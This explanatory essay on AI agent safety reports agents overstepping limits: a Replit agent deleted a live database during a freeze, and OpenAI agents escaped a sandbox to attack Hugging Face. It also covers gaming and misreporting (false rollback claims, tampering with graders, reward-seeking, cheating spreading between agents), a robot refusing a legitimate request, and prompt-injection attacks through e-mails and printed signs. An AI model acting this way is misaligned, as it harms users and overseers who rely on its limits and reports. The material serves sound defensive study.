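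Suppose the user writes, "Send Alice the report she asks for in her latest e-mail." The first model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a short program. In simplified form:

```python
email = latest_email(sender="alice@example.com")
name = extract("name of the requested report", email)
report = find_file(name)
send_email(to="alice@example.com", attachment=report)
```

An interpreter runs the program one line at a time. For the second line, it gives the e-mail to the second model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return a value. The planner never receives the e-mail. If the e-mail contains a request to forward files to a stranger, the attack fails because the program has no step that sends anything to a stranger.

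An attacker who has taken over Alice's account could still change a value. The e-mail might make the reader give "tax return" as the name of the report, and the program would then send the tax return to Alice's account. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it, and a fixed policy checks these labels before each tool call. If only the user may read the tax return, the policy blocks the call that would send it to Alice.

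*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox that restricts which services an agent can reach. If the sandbox allows e-mail, an attacker can still use the agent to send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks the data itself, and rewording the attack doesn't help it get past that check. CaMeL also works with models that a company can't retrain.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it is inflexible. The planner has to write the program before the e-mail has been read, so CaMeL doesn't suit a request like "do whatever the tutorial says". Many other tasks also require alternating between planning and acting, as the Internet Softbot's did. Someone also has to write the policies and keep the labels correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans inherit features of Python that make it hard to prove where data can flow.

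Policies are hardest to write for agents that click. A call to `send_email` names its recipient, which a policy can check, but the coordinates of a click, such as (210, 237), don't show what it will do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes difficult to write and easy to break. CaMeL also can't stop a hostile e-mail from distorting its own summary, since the model summarizing the e-mail has to read it.

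Despite these limits, CaMeL offers the strongest protection for routine office work done through function calls, where developers know the steps and the permitted recipients in advance. For open-ended research or computer use, developers still depend mostly on training, on filters, and on removing one of Willison's three conditions.

### Printed signs and machines with cameras

A robot that understands written language can also receive hostile instructions through its camera. *CHAI* (2025) describes printed signs designed to mislead three systems that used models to interpret images: one chose a drone's emergency landing site, one made driving decisions and one tracked a target. A search program chose the signs' wording and adjusted their appearance. The attacks succeeded up to 93% of the time and worked across different languages, weather conditions and viewpoints. Printed signs also misled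 a real robotic vehicle.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers similar attacks on household robots, such as a notice on a kitchen counter or a label on an appliance. The study's robot software couldn't read text in images, so the researchers added the words directly to its list of observations. This tests whether the language model follows the words, but not whether the camera would have picked them up.

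Ignoring all signs would be dangerous too. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user asked a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box. A handwritten note warned that the paint was wet, but GPT-4o, which controlled the arm, ignored it. In another trial, GPT-4o refused a legitimate request when a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". Software that the researchers added handled both cases correctly, but these are two selected examples with an old model. All three studies appeared before GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how well the newest models would resist such instructions when controlling robots.

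The attack works the same way with or without a body, because a sign and an e-mail both end up as input to a model that follows instructions. But someone has to put the sign where the robot will pass, which is much more work than sending an e-mail to a thousand people. Once the robot reads the sign, it can do harm just by moving, even without private data or an internet connection.

Agents with bodies also need different defences. An office assistant can treat strangers' messages as data, but a self-driving car has to obey a stranger who holds up a stop sign at roadworks. *CHAI* concludes that a robot must judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. A fixed plan like CaMeL's would prevent a false sign from redirecting the robot, but it would also prevent a real warning from stopping it. Limits on force and speed in the lower control layers can make a collision less harmful,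 but they wouldn't stop a drone from following a false sign and landing gently on a busy road.

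## Accidents and cheating by agents with tools

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by carrying out a request in a way the user didn't want. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) studied this problem in software agents. Its title refers to the rule in Isaac Asimov's stories that a robot must not injure people, even if ordered to. One of the paper's examples is an agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Checking only whether the space was freed wouldn't catch the mistake.

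### Rules about what to leave alone

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule for a planner. `dont-disturb` protects a condition throughout the task, while `restore` lets the agent change something temporarily if it changes it back by the end. Let *W*₀ be the state before the agent starts, *W*ⱼ the state after action *j*, and *W*ₙ the final state. A plan satisfies

- `dont-disturb(C)` if, whenever *C* is true in *W*₀, it is also true in every later state *W*₁, …, *W*ₙ
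- `restore(C)` if, whenever *C* is true in *W*₀, it is also true in *W*ₙ, unless the user's goal requires *C* to be false.

`dont-disturb` outranks the user's request, so the agent must refuse if it can't find a plan that obeys the rule. `restore` ranks below the request.

Suppose a 100-gigabyte disk is 93% full and the agent has to get it below 90%. Deleting `results.csv`, a 5-gigabyte file with no backup, would free enough space. But the user has set the rule `dont-disturb(on_tape(f) or exists(f))`, which means every file must be on a backup tape or still exist on the disk.

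| State | On tape | On disk | Rule | Disk use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Yes | Holds | 93% |
| After deleting the file at once | No | No | Broken | 88% |
| After copying it to tape | Yes | Yes | Holds | 93% |
| After copying it, then deleting it | Yes | No | Holds | 88% |

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks the action's effects against every rule. Deleting the file would break the rule, so the planner either adds a step that copies the file to tape or looks for another way to free space. If an effect occurs only under certain conditions, the planner can prevent it by making sure those conditions don't hold. For example, moving a file overwrites another one only if the new folder already contains a file of that name.

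The rules protect only what was true at the start. If everyone can already read a private file, the agent doesn't have to fix that. This means the rules can never contradict each other, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

A typical use of `restore` is in searching old mail. The agent unpacks the compressed files, finds the message and compresses the files again. Weld and Etzioni found this kind of tidying easy in the cases they tried, because most of the actions had an inverse.

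The rule about backups doesn't check how old the backup is, though. `on_tape` is true even if the tape holds last month's version, so the planner would allow a deletion that loses a month's work. The user could write a stricter rule, but only after thinking of the problem. The planner also assumes that the agent has complete information, that every action has its expected effect and that nobody else changes anything. It can't account for a 2% chance that the tape is unreadable, and it won't detect that a colleague has just started using the file.

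Some harm is also a matter of degree. An agent has to use some paper to print a report, but it can use too much. Weld and Etzioni suggest a rule to use as little of a resource as possible, but the planner might then have to examine every possible plan to find the one that uses the least. They also considered having the agent stop people from harming themselves, but expected users to find this extremely annoying.

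A user can give a language model a rule in ordinary words, and the model can often work out what the rule covers. But the model doesn't test each action against each rule, as the planner does, so it can still write a tool call that breaks a rule in its context.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The AI Incident Database's *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025) records that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to show him all proposed changes first. A "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, was also in force.

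The agent still had access to the live database and deleted the data. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation said a rollback would reverse database changes. A rollback also discards everything else that has changed since the checkpoint, so if Lemkin had believed the agent and worked for another week before trying one, he would have lost that week's changes too.

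The agent also wrote later that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model explains its past actions by generating more text, which can be as wrong as the agent's statement about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback. Separating the databases is probably the more important fix, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

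### Agents that left their sandbox

A much larger accident happened a year later, when OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, in a sandbox that was supposed to be offline. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they searched for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

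The agents' task was to hack, but only inside the benchmark. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved. Resetting OpenAI's sandbox wouldn't undo anything on Hugging Face's computers, and repairing those computers wouldn't take back any private data that the agents had already copied.

In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents also took unauthorised actions online. Such behaviour occurs outside hacking tests too. Felony Bench, a satirical list of incidents, cites a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC that an assistant built on an Anthropic model exploited weak access checks in a gym's software to cancel other people's classes. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its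 most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

### Measuring how often agents do damage

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone. The list can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well.

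Measuring how often agents take risky actions requires tests, which would be dangerous to run on a real bank account. In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 in place of the tools. If the agent wrote a command to transfer money, GPT-4 generated a plausible reply from the bank, and no money moved. Another model then checked the whole record for risky actions. The 144 test cases covered 36 sets of tools, and many of the requests left out an important detail, so the agent had to check or ask instead of guessing.

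Even the safest agent tested in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers judged that only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would have been real-world failures. The models ToolEmu tested are long obsolete, but developers still use simulated tools for training.

Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran the prompt-injection competitions, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

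In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams use to build their software. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` constraint could forbid deleting files that are in use, but the agent would still have to find out who was using them.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
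|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences near the top of the table mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one of them and never in the others scores 4%, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance variation of this kind can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The score also counts side effects and attempts to fool the scorer together. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

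Cheating is hard to count because a person or a model often has to read the agent's record to find it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a model to read the records and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This is more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

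### How training can favour cheating

Suppose developers train a coding agent to fix bugs, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The agent can earn the reward by fixing the bug, but also by editing the tests or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The reward is the same in every case, so training reinforces whichever method the agent used to make the tests pass.

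How strongly it reinforces cheating depends on how hard the task is. Say that one attempt in ten cheats, and that cheating works 90% of the time. If the bug is so hard that honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, the average reward in a large group is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

and the standard deviation is 0.384. GRPO compares each attempt with this average. Cheating attempts get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.18) / 0.384 ≈ +1.87, and honest ones get −0.21, so cheating becomes more common. With an easy bug that honest attempts fix 95% of the time, the averages are −0.20 for cheating and +0.02 for honest work.

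The pressure to cheat is therefore strongest on tasks the agent can't do honestly, including those made impossible by a faulty test. This is one reason DeepSeek inspects its training tasks for such faults.

Developers can also use a detector to catch cheating and give it a reward of 0. In the hard example, a detector that catches 80% of cheating attempts still leaves cheating with an 18% success rate, compared with 10% for honest work. The detector would have to catch at least 89% for honest work to be rewarded more often. Training would also reward only the cheating that the detector misses, which can teach the agent to hide it.

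Cheating may also spread beyond the tasks where the agent learned it. Faisal reports that in research published by Anthropic in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

### Siding with the grader

An agent trained this way might learn only a few tricks, such as editing tests. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing.

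Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finished tasks.
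4. They gave both copies the same coding task, in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply copy behavior from them. The documents also had to mention both parties, because in early experiments, when they mentioned only one, the models often assumed that the other wanted the same thing.

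The researchers used two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a training run that had no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Even before it was trained on any documents, the late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the 9% is the most informative figure. The model could keep its promises, and mostly did once it believed the grader wanted it to.

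Training a model to cheat made it more sensitive to the grader in general. The gpt-oss-120b model that OpenAI released shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. After it was trained to cheat, the average shift was 86 points.

The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the tests used intermediate versions without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Although o3 is now old, newer released models have cheated too. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same harness.

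A few months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but OpenAI has probably reduced this kind of cheating. The rate could also be low because a reward-seeking model behaves well when it recognises a test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user and the grader as a test and took the user's side. The 0.8% is therefore good evidence about behaviour in tests like Gray Swan's, but weaker evidence about work that nobody will check.

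### Undoing mistakes and multiplying them

Software agents may be safer than robots because their mistakes are easier to undo. Lemkin got his database back, but a burn from a robot can't be reversed. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, offers some evidence. It collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. About 41% of the incidents did no real damage, and 38% caused a loss that the user could recover. Another 17% took significant effort or expense to repair, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. A language model sorted these unverified reports, which may leave out less obvious mistakes that users never noticed.

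However, software agents act faster than robots, in many copies and at any distance. If a household robot breaks one cup a minute and its owner stops it after three minutes, it has broken three cups. But if a thousand copies of a billing agent each send one wrong bill a minute and the company notices after an hour, they have sent 60,000 wrong bills. Even if the company can correct 99% of them, 600 customers still suffer a loss.

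Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake, and they can learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents built on six leading models shared a record of their work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

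For a single mistake, an agent working on files with good backups is safer than a robot working next to people, because the robot can injure someone before anyone has time to react. But total harm also depends on how many mistakes happen before someone steps in, and a robot's body limits how many it can make. Backups also stop being enough once an agent reaches outside the systems its operator can restore, as happened with Hugging Face. Robots can also fail in large numbers, since a faulty update could reach a thousand of them overnight, but each could damage only what was in front of it unless it also had software tools.

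### Permissions, staged changes and confirmation

The most direct safeguard is to give an agent only the access its task requires. Replit's agent, for example, needed a development database with test data, not permission to delete live records. Limiting access can work even if the model misunderstands or ignores an instruction. The evidence for this safeguard comes mostly from accidents. It can also fail, as the ExploitGym sandbox did, though the sandbox was meant to limit what agents could reach. OpenAI has since said that its frontier models will no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

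Permissions are also fairly coarse. The agent that cleaned the build cache needed permission to delete files, and that permission covers files another team is using as well as abandoned ones.

Staged execution can help with cases like that. Instead of deleting the file, the harness could move it to a holding area for a week, and the other team would probably notice it was missing. With a database, the harness could run the deletion inside a transaction and count the affected records before committing it. If a request to remove one test account would affect 1,200 executives, the harness cancels it.

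The software made no mistakes in the e-mail test of *Atomix*, which is experimental evidence for staging. The developer still has to label the tools correctly and decide what to check before the changes take effect. Files held for a week also keep taking up disk space until the week is over.

Requiring confirmation leaves the decision to a person. Lemkin had asked for this when he told the agent to show him every change first, but he had to rely on the agent to comply. A harness can enforce confirmation by refusing to run a destructive call until the user approves it. The approval request should state the consequences, such as "delete 1,200 executives' records from the live database", not just "clean up data".

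There is less direct evidence that confirmation prevents accidents. Weld and Etzioni mention the familiar prompt asking whether users really want to delete all their files, which many people have learned to click through. Confirmation also works only if the agent asks someone who knows the answer. A user who wants more disk space would approve deleting a 9,100-megabyte file, so the agent should ask the team that was using it.
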